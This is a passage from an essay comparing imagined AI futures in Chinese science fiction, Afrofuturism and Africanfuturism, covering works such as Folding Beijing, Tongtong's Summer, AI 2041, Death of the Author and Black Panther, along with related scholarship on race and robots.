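Nobody in the story rebels. Hao said in an interview that rebellion was a cliché in science fiction, and that most people care about their families, love, power and wealth and rarely examine how society as a whole works. Rojas finds this contentment darker than anything in contemporary China, and close to the opposite of Maoism, which told the poor not to accept their fate. Lao Dao's relationships make his life bearable but don't change how the city works. Two young neighbours look after his daughter and sometimes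 make him porridge, and when they quarrel with the rent collector over a heating charge, Lao Dao pays it.

### Old men who look after each other

Family is much more central to "Tongtong's Summer" (2014) by Xia Jia, the pen name of Wang Yao, who teaches Chinese literature at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Black Gate's *A to Z Review* (2024), Tongtong's grandfather needs more care than the family can provide, so her father brings home a prototype robot called Ah Fu. Tongtong soon realizes that a person is operating it remotely. The operator, whom she calls Uncle Wang, can look after more people because he does not have to travel. Remote work also lets the company match operators with clients, and Uncle Wang, for instance, understands the grandfather's dialect.

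According to Writing Atlas' summary of *Tongtong's Summer*, Uncle Wang, a student intern, plays chess with the grandfather and always loses. One of the grandfather's friends also has an Ah Fu and the same complaint about weak opponents, so Uncle Wang lets the grandfather control his friend's robot. The two men play chess and then begin to look after each other. When the friend nearly has a heart attack, the grandfather gives him chest compressions through the robot and calls for help.

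The robots relieve a shortage of carers by letting people who need care also give it. An Ah Fu does very little by itself and is useful because it lets one person be present in another's room. Zuckerberg's agent, by contrast, does things for its owner without anyone else's help. Xia also shows that closeness between people can be unwelcome. Tongtong receives glasses that keep her in touch with her grandfather when she goes out to play, but she becomes reluctant to wear them when she learns that he can see what she is doing.

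Some of this has since become real. In October 2025, Newsgd's *Cooking meals for child 1,800 km away becomes possible* advertised a humanoid robot from Guangdong as a way for a parent to help a distant family. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches World's First Senior Care Station Equipped with Robots* (2026) describes a centre with more than 40 types of robot. It shows an elderly woman playing Chinese chess against one, whereas in Xia's story her opponent would have been a friend.

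Xiaowei Wang, who writes about technology and labour in China, expects a less dramatic change. She told Turning Point for *The Robot Helps, but It's Not the Same as Someone Staying* (2026) that AI would enter elder care through more of the cameras, video calls and remote check-ins that families already use. These resemble Xia's remote operator, but a camera lets relatives check on an old man without giving him a way to help anyone else.

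### One owner of a whole planet

Liu Cixin is best known for the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. In his story *The Wages of Humanity*, which won China's Galaxy Award for 2005, the world's richest tycoons pay an assassin to kill the three poorest people on Earth. Aliens have taken control of the planet and plan to move humanity to a reservation, where everyone will have the standard of living that the poorest person has now. The rich have therefore been giving away money as fast as they can to raise that minimum, and anyone who refuses it could leave everyone else poorer.

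The aliens come from a planet where machines enforced laws that protected private property absolutely. Rich families could buy an education that raised their children's intelligence, so poor children could not compete. Wealth grew more concentrated until one person owned everything, including the air and water. Everyone else lived in sealed homes and recycled their own breath, until the owner told them to leave the planet.

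The owner achieved this lawfully, through a long series of purchases. Two decades later, a critic of *AI 2040* feared much the same result from tradable claims to galaxies. The American company leaders kept private ownership of AI with little discussion, while Liu made it the cause of the catastrophe. But he was hardly more hopeful about collective action. In his story, an occupying army brings about redistribution, and the tycoons share their money only to protect themselves.

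The Chinese title of Liu's *The Wages of Humanity* contains *shanyang*, a verb normally used for supporting elderly parents. A Chinese reader would notice that the aliens are offering to support humans as people support ageing parents. The English title loses this family theme, since "wages" suggests an employer. Liu also used *shanyang* in the title of a companion story, "Taking Care of Gods". As Slashdot's *China's Arthur C. Clarke* relates, the gods in that story are the aliens who engineered life on Earth. They return as old men with canes and ask humanity to take them in out of filial duty.

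### A currency of good deeds

Chen Qiufan's *Dreaming of Plenitude* appears in *AI 2041* (2021), which pairs his stories with commentary by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee. The story is set in Australia in 2041, where clean energy costs almost nothing and a "Basic Life Card" pays for food, housing, health care and transport. But automation has put many young people out of work, and they rioted in the early 2030s because the country had grown rich without them. The government therefore introduced a second currency, Moola, which people earn by helping others.

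A wristband records conversations between volunteers and the people they help. AI scores the work for its difficulty, its value to the community and other qualities, but gives most weight to the satisfaction of the person helped, who has to confirm the service. High scorers' wristbands glow in many colours. The government meant to reward honourable service instead of wealth, but employers began to prefer applicants with high scores, and young people started bribing clients and staging conversations. In the story, Aboriginal Australians make up 5% of the population but 35% of unemployed people under 25. They earn Moola more slowly than average, and critics worry that clients' prejudice may affect the scores.

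Chen best shows what goes wrong in a small incident between Keira, a 21-year-old Aboriginal woman, and Joanna, the retired marine scientist with early Alzheimer's disease whom she looks after. Joanna keeps putting off confirming Keira's service, and later admits that she was afraid Keira would leave once she had the points. Because the system ties Keira's reward to that confirmation, a lonely client has a reason to delay it.

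Chen's story works well as a criticism of the reputation economy that Amodei considered, but its ending is as individualistic as almost anything in the Californian essays. Keira starts an online movement to reform the scheme so that it recognizes every step of "an individual's road to self-realization". The government then hires her to help train a smarter AI that can measure this. Nobody in the story discusses who owns the AI.

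Blood Knife's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a hostile review of the book, notes that Lee would restrict purchases with the card so that people can't buy alcohol or opioids. In another chapter, a basic income leads to mass depression and drug addiction, the government repeals it, and some of the unemployed get fake jobs in a virtual world. This policy resembles that of the rulers in Hao's folding city, although Lee and Chen present it as a solution.

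| Story | Who wrote it | Whose good life | Plenty and its owner | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Folding Beijing* | An economics student | Five million privileged residents | Time, space and good food, mostly for First Space | Senior officials |
| "Tongtong's Summer" | A literary scholar | A family and its friends | Care and company, through a firm's robots | Old people, once they can control the robots |
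| *The Wages of Humanity* | An engineer | In the end, only the owner's | Everything, including air, owned by one person | The owner, and later the occupying aliens |
| *Dreaming of Plenitude* | A novelist, with a technology investor | Individuals who want recognition | Basic goods on a card; owner of the AI not discussed | The government, a scoring system and satisfied clients |

### Relational futures and the writers who doubt them

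Some readers think Chinese science fiction offers relational or collective futures, in which a good life depends more on family, ancestors or the nation than on personal choice. Joshua Rothman, quoted on Slashdot, doubted that any Western science-fiction writer had explored filial piety as thoroughly as Liu Cixin. Publishers Weekly's *A Summer Beyond Your Reach* describes a Xia Jia story in which people considering an arranged marriage send out digital copies of themselves to simulate the dates, the family meetings and even the pregnancies. In *Reimagining Care and Empathy in Chinese Science Fiction*, Ma (2024) studied three stories by newer women writers about how technology changes what people owe each other.

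Chinese and American attitudes to robots may differ too. Virginia Conn, a scholar of Chinese science fiction, says in Domino Theory's *The Robotics of Liberation and Control* that robot uprisings are much less common in Chinese stories than in American ones. She and another scholar, Nathaniel Isaacson, think the history of slavery makes Americans uneasy about handing over housework, even to a machine. In China, socialists had promised to free people from housework. In *Little Smarty Travels to the Future*, a popular 1978 children's novel, a household robot called Iron Egg does the chores while the mother works as a scholar. *Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?* describes an AI safety founder who began a pitch with the Golem, the clay figure that turns on its makers. The essayist, by contrast, grew up in China with stories of gods who repaired the sky for humans.

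Several of the best-known writers, however, reject the idea of a Chinese essence. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* reports that Xia said at a 2020 seminar that no such essence exists and that the differences come from China's particular experience of modernization. She had already taken up the question in her 2014 essay *What Makes Chinese Science Fiction Chinese?* In a passage that Barnes & Noble's *Narratives of Modernization* quotes, she explained the "Chinese Dream" as the revival of the nation in the modern era. That hope is collective, but it responds to a period when the West was more powerful, and an ancient philosophy alone would not have produced it.

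Chen told the seminar that his generation began by imitating Western writers and still worked in their tradition. He thought that adding Chinese symbols or expressions to a story was laboured, though he hoped for a future with a truly Chinese order of science and technology. Baoshu, another novelist, saw lineage, filial piety and the heavenly Tao in many works, but did not want "Chineseness" to become a rule for writers. A researcher who uses the name Sanfeng said it would be hard to exaggerate the influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series, on recent Chinese stories about AI. The examples included stories by Xia, Chen, Baoshu and Hao.

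Ooi reports in *Chinese Science Fiction* that there is wide agreement that the genre came from the West. Kaminski (2021) compares Liu Cixin's fiction about migration into space with that of the American novelist Neal Stephenson, and concludes that modern pragmatic philosophy is a better explanation than Judeo-Christian religion for the ethic of treating nature as something to use.

In Sixth Tone's *The Questionable 'Chinese-ness' of Chinese Sci-Fi* (2022), an academic who translates the genre complains that conferences put Liu, Chen and Hao on one panel because they are Chinese. The translator thinks this makes as little sense as grouping Arthur C. Clarke, Philip K. Dick and Margaret Atwood. The essay blames both foreign readers, who want something exotic, and Chinese officials, who want a cultural export. Chen calls himself "a world writer who writes in Chinese".

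Stories centred on the family can also show conflict within it. In one by Tang Fei that Domino Theory describes, an AI runs the household and frees the wife from chores, but only her husband can configure it. In another, a preference for sons has left too few women to marry, and a man divorces his robot wife because she is too obedient. In *Trauma, Artificial Intelligence, Capitalism*, Ban Wang finds that the people in Hao's stories about AI are bent on success and productivity, as characters in a novel about Palo Alto might be.

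Changes in Chinese science fiction over time are more informative than any single comparison with the West. Isaacson contrasts "Tongtong's Summer" with *Dislocation*, a 1980s film comedy in which a man makes a robot to attend his meetings and banquets. He sees a shift from robots that do "socialist" work to robots that perform a child's duties to their parents. The falling number of young people explains this shift better than tradition does, because filial piety was at least as familiar in the 1980s as it is now. If that is right, fiction from Italy and Japan, which are also ageing, should include robots that care for the elderly too.

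The novelist Ken Liu, who translated two of the four stories, reaches a similar view by different reasoning. He wrote in Reactor that imbalance stood out in the stories he had collected, because two generations of Chinese people have lived through changes that took centuries in the West. He thought the stories' worlds were utopian for some people and dystopian for others. That description fits *Folding Beijing* well, and it would also fit a story about San Francisco in which a lab employee steps over a man sleeping on the pavement.

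The relational thesis is therefore a fair description of some subjects Chinese writers choose, particularly old age and family. It is much weaker on ownership and power, where the four stories have little in common. Experiments with Chinese participants are a better guide than novels to what the Chinese public wants.

### What reaches readers in English

Readers who know these stories only in English depend on a few people. Ken Liu, an American, translated *Folding Beijing* and "Tongtong's Summer" and put both in *Invisible Planets* (2016), the first English anthology of contemporary Chinese science fiction. He also translated the first and third volumes of the trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*. He warned readers of Reactor that Americans tend to interpret every Chinese story as dystopian and as a comment on relations with the West, and admitted that he was not free of these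 biases.

Prizes narrow the selection further. The Galaxy and Hugo Awards are both decided by popular vote, which favours stories that already suit the voters. Readers of a Chinese magazine vote for the Galaxy Awards, and Liu Cixin won nine of them in eleven years. English-language accounts of the genre in the early twenty-first century are overwhelmingly about him, according to Vector's *Accelerated History* (2021), which suggests that English-speaking readers recognize the Galaxy Award largely because publishers have used it to promote him. Hugo voters are mostly English-speaking fans, and they gave an award to *Folding Beijing* in 2016.

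The selection of stories available in translation also varies by language. According to an interview in SFRA Review, only 34 translations had appeared in French, from 12 authors, when English had more than 200. Some writers now write with foreign readers in mind from the start. "Tongtong's Summer" appeared in English in the same year as in Chinese, and Sixth Tone reports that writers wonder whether to make their work easier to translate or more visibly Chinese. Stories written to satisfy foreign curiosity about China are poor evidence of Chinese authors' own assumptions.

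Publishers in China need official approval for what they print. *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* reports that these rules have made websites, games and message boards more important outlets. Hua Li, a literary scholar, told Domino Theory that public displays such as the dancing robots at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala encourage writers to be positive about robots, in line with government policy. But foreigners can exaggerate the controls. In 2011 the broadcasting regulator discouraged television dramas in which people travel back to imperial China, and according to Rojas, many Western outlets reported that China had banned time travel.

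The controls also make omissions weaker evidence of cultural defaults, because an author in Beijing who leaves out elections may have thought about them a great deal. What these authors include is more reliable evidence, and the controls have still allowed a story in which an official deliberately makes fifty million people sleep through most of their lives.

Links to the technology industry are the last filter on Chinese science fiction. Conn told Domino Theory that technology companies tend to back the genre, and that even critical stories about upcoming products help make those products seem normal. Chen worked for Google and Baidu before becoming a full-time writer. Yi-Ling Liu (2021), in *Sci-Fi Writer or Prophet?*, describes a period when China's science-fiction authors were regarded as oracles.

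Kai-Fu Lee, who co-wrote *AI 2041*, is a more complicated case. He was born in Taiwan, studied computer science in the United States, and worked for Apple and Microsoft before becoming president of Google China, the job Penguin mentions when introducing him to readers. He then founded an investment firm in Beijing and later an AI company. According to Conn, he has major financial stakes in technologies that the book describes. Hong Kong Review of Books (2022) praised *AI 2041* as a counterweight to the dystopias of Western science fiction. It does contrast with *The Matrix*, but its vision is similar to that of *Machines of Loving Grace*. An editor looking for a Chinese vision of abundance could easily choose this book, even though Lee spent much of his career in American companies.

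### Executives, officials and philosophers

In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was now a certainty, but only a first step toward the goal of superintelligence that could improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of their daily work so that they could create and explore. Superintelligence would then produce "super scientists" who would cure diseases, invent materials and solve the problem of clean energy. Wu said each person might one day have a hundred advanced chips running on their behalf.

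Altman or Hassabis could have given most of that speech. It listed the same benefits and described a similar next stage in history, and Alibaba, like their companies, sells the computing power that such a future would need. Wu did not mention filial piety or address what would happen to someone like Lao Dao, whose daily work is all he has. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company, came closer to Hao's concerns that November. He told a conference in Wuzhen that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should act as society's defenders. But Amodei, who runs an American AI company, has issued similar warnings.

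Two speeches are limited evidence, and company leaders at Chinese conferences are speaking to the government as well as investors. Still, the speeches support the view that a company's position shapes its leader's picture of the future more than nationality does. Chinese executives sound more like American executives than like Hao, Xia or Liu Cixin. They also sound quite like *AI 2041*, which an executive helped to write.

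By contrast, the "AI Plus" programme that China's cabinet published in August 2025 is mostly about putting existing AI to work, with little about life after superintelligence. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. One passage calls for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. This is a mild form of the old man's reasoning in *Folding Beijing*, and none of the American company leaders' essays gives the state that role.

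Official language can exaggerate the contrast with the West. For *The Fiction of "Socialist AI"*, Li interviewed political and corporate figures in China and analysed policy documents and company statements. Li found that both groups want rapid AI development so that China can match advanced Western countries, but also present "socialist AI" as an alternative to the West. The AI race that American writers describe is therefore also part of how these groups in China think about AI.

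Philosophers have gone furthest in looking for an alternative. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), edited by Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, brings together Chinese thinkers who draw on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas. Song has suggested that these traditions make very capable AI less frightening because they teach that humans are part of nature rather than above it, and that the world keeps changing. But Zhao Tingyang, one of the most prominent contributors, has warned against giving machines self-awareness and regards unlimited technological progress as a gamble. Chinese philosophers who worry about AI may have more in common with worried philosophers at Oxford than with the head of Alibaba.

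Xia Jia has become sceptical about the whole subject. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, she describes attending an online talk during the pandemic about using AI to control infections. She asked how the models would keep people one metre apart in a queue that included children, couples and people in wheelchairs, and the speaker had no answer. She concluded that technical progress consists partly of leaving out problems that technology cannot solve. Her essay ends with people stuck at home, in hospitals and in queues, with "no gods, no saviors, no super AI" coming to help them.

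## Afrofuturism and Africanfuturism

Chinese novelists disagree about whether "Chinese science fiction" is a useful label. Black writers have had a similar argument about "Afrofuturism", partly because a white American critic, Mark Dery, coined the word. His *Black to the Future* (1994, first published in a journal in 1993) contains interviews with the novelist Samuel R. Delany, the critic Greg Tate and the scholar Tricia Rose, all African American. In the introduction, Dery proposed "Afrofuturism", "for want of a better term", as a name for speculative fiction about African-American concerns in an age of technology. He also applied it to African-American art and music that borrow images of machines and the future.

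Dery also asked whether a community could imagine possible futures if others had deliberately erased its past and it had used up its energy searching for traces of it. Wabuke (2020), in *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature*, takes the question as a dismissal and objects that Dery wrote as if Black history began in 1619, when the first enslaved Africans reached Virginia. Calling the question a dismissal is a little unfair, since Dery went on to name people who had imagined such futures, including the jazz musician Sun Ra and the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat. But Wabuke is right that Dery's scope is too narrow. His definition excludes *The Rape of Shavi* (1983), the Nigerian writer Buchi Emecheta's novel about a free African kingdom that suffers when Europeans fleeing a nuclear war stumble upon it.

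### The trade in African disaster

The British-Ghanaian writer Kodwo Eshun gave Afrofuturism a more political purpose. In *Further Considerations on Afrofuturism*, Eshun (2003) imagines archaeologists from a future United States of Africa digging up a museum from the early twenty-first century. They notice how much effort Black intellectuals had put into recovering the past. Philosophers such as Hegel had denied that Africa had a history, so these intellectuals first had to prove that it did, and speculating about the future seemed like neglecting the dead. Africans also had reason to distrust grand plans, because the first attempt to unite the continent ended when Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah fell from power in 1966.

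Eshun thought this left the future to other people, who were making money from it. While companies advertise a bright future, multinationals and charities commission forecasts of African drought, disease and early death. He called these forecasts "market dystopias" and wrote that in them "Africa is always the zone of the absolute dystopia." He complained that they demoralize the people they describe and are stated with a certainty that nobody has.

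*Race Re(con)figurations through Speculative & Environmental Futurity*, an essay that quotes this passage, applies it to a 2013 World Bank video. The video begins with a temperature rise of 2°C by 2040, with arrows leading to drought, crop failure and hunger. In the captions, the World Bank predicts ten million more malnourished children by 2050 and a loss of up to 90% of cropland. It then warns that the effects on Africa could harm economies around the world. The World Bank also promotes financial products for the kinds of risk it forecasts, such as catastrophe insurance pools and natural disaster derivatives.

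A drought forecast can be accurate even if somebody profits from it by selling drought insurance, and the insurance may help farmers. Eshun's complaint applies better to the presentation, because an arrow makes a possibility look like a fact and leaves out what Africans might do about it. His "always" is also too strong, since Amodei, a company leader, includes sub-Saharan Africa in his utopia, with a dream of 20% annual growth. But Amodei is also an outsider describing what will happen to Africans.

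The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund may have helped African science fiction to grow when they began asking poor countries for long-term plans to reduce poverty. In *African Science Fiction and the Planning Imagination*, the literary scholar Matthew Eatough traces the genre's recent popularity to these requests, which he thinks encouraged fiction about the long term.

### Why Okorafor wanted another word

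In 2018 the South African writer Mohale Mashigo wrote that "Africans, living in Africa, need something entirely different from Afrofuturism", and invited somebody else to name it. The following year the Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor published "Africanfuturism Defined" on her blog. She defines Africanfuturism as science fiction that is rooted first in African culture, history, mythology and points of view, then branches out to the diaspora, and "does not privilege or center the West". The introduction to *Africanfuturism* (2020), Brittle Paper's anthology of eight stories, quotes her definition at length.

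Okorafor said she made the change because Afrofuturism had several definitions, and some of the best known did not describe her work. She illustrated the difference with Wakanda, the African kingdom in the film *Black Panther*. Wakanda would build its first outpost in Oakland, California, in an Afrofuturist story, and in a neighbouring African country in an Africanfuturist one.

Eshun later acknowledged that artists and critics in Africa had been making the same complaint, that the Afrofuturism of the 1990s took little or no account of African futures. An essay from Apex Book Company defends the older term, arguing that Black Americans never tried to push African creators aside and that regional futures need not compete. Both positions are reasonable, because the term can accurately describe Black American visions of the future without covering African ones.

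Okorafor also wrote in her definition that Africanfuturism "skews optimistic". In an interview for the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Future of Storytelling in the Age of AI* (2025), she said the line was a jab at the Western view of Africa as a place of poverty, disease and war. The stories can be dark and bloody, but they come from people with "skin in the game".

Her definition covers both who writes the stories, mostly people of African descent, and what the stories contain. That is sensible for a literary label, but it makes it hard to test whether writers' backgrounds shape what they imagine. A novel by a writer in Accra about a start-up founder in Palo Alto falls outside the label, so researchers cannot use the label to measure how often African authors write such books.

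### Two stories about machines and one about a kingdom

The three works below involve advanced machines, but none tries to forecast what AGI would do to an economy.

| Work | Made by and for | Whose good life | Plenty and its owner | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Death of the Author* (2025) | A Nigerian-American novelist with an American publisher | A disabled writer; robots after humanity | Prosthetics from a billionaire's company; stories that robots exchange | The writer, against her family's wishes; no one among the robots |
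| "A Dream of Electric Mothers" (2022) | A Nigerian engineer and author, for an American publisher's anthology | A nation, including its dead | The knowledge of earlier generations, kept by the state | Ministers who consult their ancestors |
| *Black Panther* (2018) | An African-American director, for a studio that Disney owns | Wakandans, and later some Black Americans | A rare metal under royal control | A king |

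#### Death of the Author

Okorafor was born in Cincinnati and lives in Phoenix. Her novel debuted on many American bestseller lists, according to The National (2025). It tells two stories in alternating chapters. *Death of the Author by Nnedi Okorafor (Review)* (2025) describes both in full.

In one, Zelu, a Nigerian-American woman who has used a wheelchair since falling from a tree as a child, loses her teaching job and writes a hugely successful novel about robots. A technology billionaire then offers her experimental robotic leg supports that let her walk. The supports are too expensive to sell, and he wants the publicity. Her parents rightly suspect his motives, but they also assume that she can't make decisions about her own body.

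This half of the novel resembles Amodei's "biological freedom" more than the family care in Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer". Zelu wants her own house, legs and career, and the main obstacle is relatives who love her. An American upbringing could explain this. So could Okorafor's temporary paralysis after an operation at 19, and people whose families will not let them make decisions tend to value independence anywhere. Other characters constantly argue with Zelu's independence, so the novel does not present it as a cultural default. A television interviewer accuses her of rejecting her identity as a disabled person. The machines also give her less control than she hoped for, since software predicts what she wants to do and moves her legs through programmed motions.

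The other story is Zelu's novel, *Rusted Robots*, set in Nigeria after humanity has almost died out. According to the opening, in Reactor's *Read an Excerpt From Nnedi Okorafor’s Death of the Author* (2024), the robots first healed the planet, as people had programmed them to, and then had nothing left to do. They edited their own code and learned to feel emotion. The narrator, Ankara, is one of the "Humes", human-shaped robots who value stories above power and control. Each keeps a library and exchanges stories with the others.

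Stories are an unusual kind of wealth because a robot can share one and still have it. Hassabis and Banks both expected conflict to fade once machines had removed scarcity, but Okorafor's robots go to war anyway. The "NoBodies", who exist only as software, set out to destroy the Humes because they want to free machines from every trace of human culture. A third group, driven mad by the beauty of the sun's interior, is coming to burn the Earth. No one has the authority to organize a defence, so Ankara has to persuade the factions one at a time, with a NoBody called Ijele living inside her body.

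Ankara believes that no machine can truly create a story. But The Massachusetts Review's *We Are What We Create* explains that, at the end, Ankara turns out to have written Zelu's half of the book, using what the last human in Nigeria told her. Kyle Garton, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, would have guessed that ChatGPT inspired it, but Okorafor had wanted to write it for thirty years.

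The novel shows a cultural default most clearly in the Hollywood version of *Rusted Robots*. According to The Republic's *Black Scholarship in Africanfuturism*, the studio moves the story from Nigeria to the United States and renames Ankara and Ijele "Yankee" and "Dot". Many fans prefer the film. The Republic also complains that Okorafor has white people and institutions, including the billionaire, help Zelu but does not examine the harm they do to others.

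#### A Dream of Electric Mothers

Wole Talabi, who edited Brittle Paper's anthology, is a Nigerian engineer and writer. His story in the 2022 anthology *Africa Risen* takes place in the Odua Republic, a West African state in an alternate history. Its ministers can't agree on how to handle a border dispute with neighbouring Dahomey, so they enter an induced dream to consult a computer that holds the recorded minds of the country's dead. The narrator, the defence minister, also hopes to meet her mother there.

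Voters in *AI 2040* trust AI because its forecasts are accurate, whereas the ministers in Talabi's story trust theirs because it consists of the people who came before them. Talabi's AI is the most collective of the visions discussed so far, since no single user gives it orders and no company sells access to it. But the living cannot vote to remove the dead, and an immigrant with no ancestors in the machine might reasonably ask who represents her. The story also keeps a cabinet, a border and a hostile neighbour, all of which would be familiar to diplomats in Washington.

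#### Wakanda

In Wakanda, much of a familiar political order survives the change of setting. A meteorite of vibranium, an almost magical metal, has given the country better technology than anyone else's, and it hides this wealth by posing as a poor nation of farmers. The throne is hereditary, but a challenger may fight the king for it. When the king's American cousin wins such a fight, he orders the army to send weapons to Black people overseas so they can overthrow their governments, and it takes a civil war to stop him.

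Characters in *Black Panther* argue about who should be king and whether to share the country's technology, but nobody proposes an election. Monarchy is a default that none of them questions. In the 2022 sequel, *Wakanda Forever*, foreign mercenaries try to steal vibranium, and Wakanda goes to war with an undersea kingdom that has its own supply. Wakanda, one of the most advanced societies in popular fiction, is therefore a hereditary state that depends on a mineral and competes with rivals for control of it.

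Two white Americans, Stan Lee and Jack Kirby, created Wakanda for Marvel comics in 1966. The sequel to *Black Panther* gives the princess's laboratory an AI called Griot, after West Africa's traditional storytellers, but it does much the same job as the assistant Marvel had already given Iron Man. African authors write about kings too. Emecheta's Shavi is a monarchy like Wakanda, but she explained how its king had to answer to his people. According to Wabuke, any child there may tell the king where he went wrong, and he might take the advice.

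At the end of the first film, the king opens a centre in Oakland to share Wakanda's knowledge. Wabuke calls this a recognizably American kind of billionaire philanthropy. It also resembles the payments to poor countries in *AI 2040*. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2018) credited the film with bringing Afrofuturism into the mainstream, but noted that people disputed its picture of Africa. The sequel took more than $700 million in three weeks, according to WPR's *‘Africanfuturism’ and dreaming of bigger, bolder African futures*. An American studio's version of an African future is probably the only one most viewers know.

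### The colour of intelligent machines

In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal described a real pattern similar to the fictional renaming of Ankara as "Yankee". They examined humanoid robots, the voices of virtual assistants, stock photographs, and films and television series. In all four, they found that designers and film-makers mostly presented intelligent machines as white, through white plastic, European features, white actors or the accents of educated white speakers. Their examples included the Terminator and Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*.

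They offered three explanations for why AI is portrayed as white. White designers may treat whiteness as the normal human appearance and reproduce it without thinking. Western culture has long associated white people with intelligence, professional status and power, so a machine with those qualities is portrayed as white. Their third and most controversial suggestion was that white AI serves a fantasy in which machines do all the work and people of colour disappear from view, even as servants.

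Cave and Dihal provide good evidence of a pattern of depicting AI as white, but weaker evidence of its causes. Prominent examples cannot establish how often artists draw AI as white, and the first explanation could account for most of these examples without the other two. An artist can copy an existing stock photograph without believing that intelligence is white. Supporting the third explanation would require evidence about what audiences want, or at least a comparison with utopias in which the servants remain.

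Earlier experiments had tested whether people show racial bias towards robots. In 2018 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to play a simulation in which they had to decide quickly whether to shoot an armed or unarmed figure. Participants showed the same bias against robots with dark surfaces as against Black people, which suggests that they saw the robots as having a race. The next year Addison, Bartneck and Yogeeswaran added brown robots to the task, and the bias disappeared, so people's reactions may depend heavily on the range of robots they see. Neither experiment measured whether people imagine intelligence as white.

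The philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that the obvious remedy, giving robots dark skin, creates another problem. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, so a company that made dark-skinned household robots would be selling something that looks like a slave. He thought engineers could avoid both problems only by making robots to which nobody could assign a race. Cave and Dihal discussed the problem in a 2021 follow-up, "Race and AI: the Diversity Dilemma", and in 2023 published *Imagining AI*, a collection about how people in many parts of the world picture intelligent machines.

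"The Whiteness of AI" now describes an earlier period. Most people in 2026 meet AI as text in a chat window, without a face or skin colour. Image generators have also made it easy to produce other pictures of the future. WPR illustrated an interview with Okorafor using "an African imagination of the future" from Midjourney, an American image generator. But someone had to ask for an African future, and people who don't specify one get the generator's default.

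Okorafor makes a stronger causal claim than Cave and Dihal. She told the Center for Digital Humanities that AI models contain "the DNA of patriarchy" because their makers want to control what they create and make it reflect them, and that looking at who built the technology is enough to see this. Surveys of the communities around AI do find mostly men, but a developer of either sex has an ordinary reason to want control over a powerful system that might otherwise cause harm. Okorafor doesn't think AI had to turn out this way or must stay this way. "Nothing is inevitable," she said, adding that users as well as creators can change it.

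### From fiction to planning

According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Science fiction can help get Africa back on the map* (2021), Africa is missing from nearly all stories about the future, or appears as a failed copy of a richer region, although 40% of the world's children will live there by 2050. Laura Pereira, Odirilwe Selomane and colleagues in South Africa therefore proposed that planners draw on Afrofuturism and Africanfuturism.

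In speculative design, designers make objects or scenes from possible futures so that people can debate them before anyone builds the real thing. Christina Harrington, Shamika Klassen and Yolanda Rankin similarly argued in 2022 that the field's standard examples had left out Black people's visions, and that it should expand to include them. Their paper's title, "All That You Touch, You Change", quotes Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*. Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt had already run remote workshops in which Black young adults designed future technologies. Unlike novels, such workshops present the visions of people who are not professional storytellers and don't have to satisfy a publisher.

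Applied African SF runs workshops and seminars and publishes an Applied African Speculative Fiction toolkit, online and as a book. It treats stories as "narrative evidence" for research, policy and activism on subjects including AI, automation and surveillance. One seminar was about the mining of African resources, another about racial stereotypes in science policy, and a third about whether science fiction can "engineer the social future of Africa".

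A story can be evidence of what a writer fears or hopes for, and it can alert an official to a consequence that a spreadsheet omits, but it can't show how likely that consequence is. The toolkit would prove useful if a ministry changed a policy because of a story and could explain what it had learned from it.

#### Gam's future-dreaming ritual

The artist Pierre-Christophe Gam asks members of the public, instead of novelists, about the future. In *Who gets to dream the future?* (2026), he attacks the futures he associates with Silicon Valley, such as brain implants that record thoughts and city-states that corporations run with AI. He blames the "dark enlightenment", a movement that wants strict hierarchy in place of democracy, and names Peter Thiel as its best-known backer. He writes that nobody gave this small circle the right to decide humanity's future.

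Who gave them the right is a good question, and Teslo asked much the same one. But Gam's description fits few of the influential texts, least of all Amodei's defence of democracy. Gam also complains of near silence about the movement, although Gebru, Torres, Lepore and many others have criticized Silicon Valley's ideas loudly for years.

Gam's own project, Toguna World, combines art, foresight and spirituality. Participants join a "future-dreaming ritual" that draws on Ifá, a West African spiritual tradition. An oracle called the *babalawo* tells philosophical tales, and participants then consider how people would eat, play, dream, pray and love in an ideal future. Gam tells them to ask what they want before asking what can be done. He spent two years using the ritual to find out the future Africans dream of. He did this work with Africans Rising, a large network of civic organizations, and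 during fellowships at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania.

Prayer appears in hardly any of the Californian visions, so a method that asks everyone about it will collect hopes that a technology executive would miss. The five verbs leave out working, owning and governing, however, so participants could describe a whole society without saying who controls its machines. Gam aims to free people from "limiting beliefs imposed by society" so that their "innermost desires" can guide them. The New Communalists of the 1960s, who hoped to change the world by changing minds, would have welcomed this aim. An African ritual, an African network and two American universities all contributed to the project, so its language of personal liberation could have come from any of them.

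### Whether these works answer the same question

Someone who works on AI scenarios could object that *AI 2040* and *Black Panther* have different subjects. *AI 2040* advises governments on superintelligence, whereas *Black Panther* is about slavery's legacy and what a lucky country owes to others. Asking the same four questions of both may show only that a policy paper and a superhero film have different purposes.

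The objection is right about several things. Readers cannot learn from these works how fast AI will improve or how two nuclear powers might verify a treaty about chips. Okorafor's robots do not discuss taxation because there is no one to tax, so the omission is not evidence of Nigerian views on property. It would also be unfair to expect Black authors to write about AGI.

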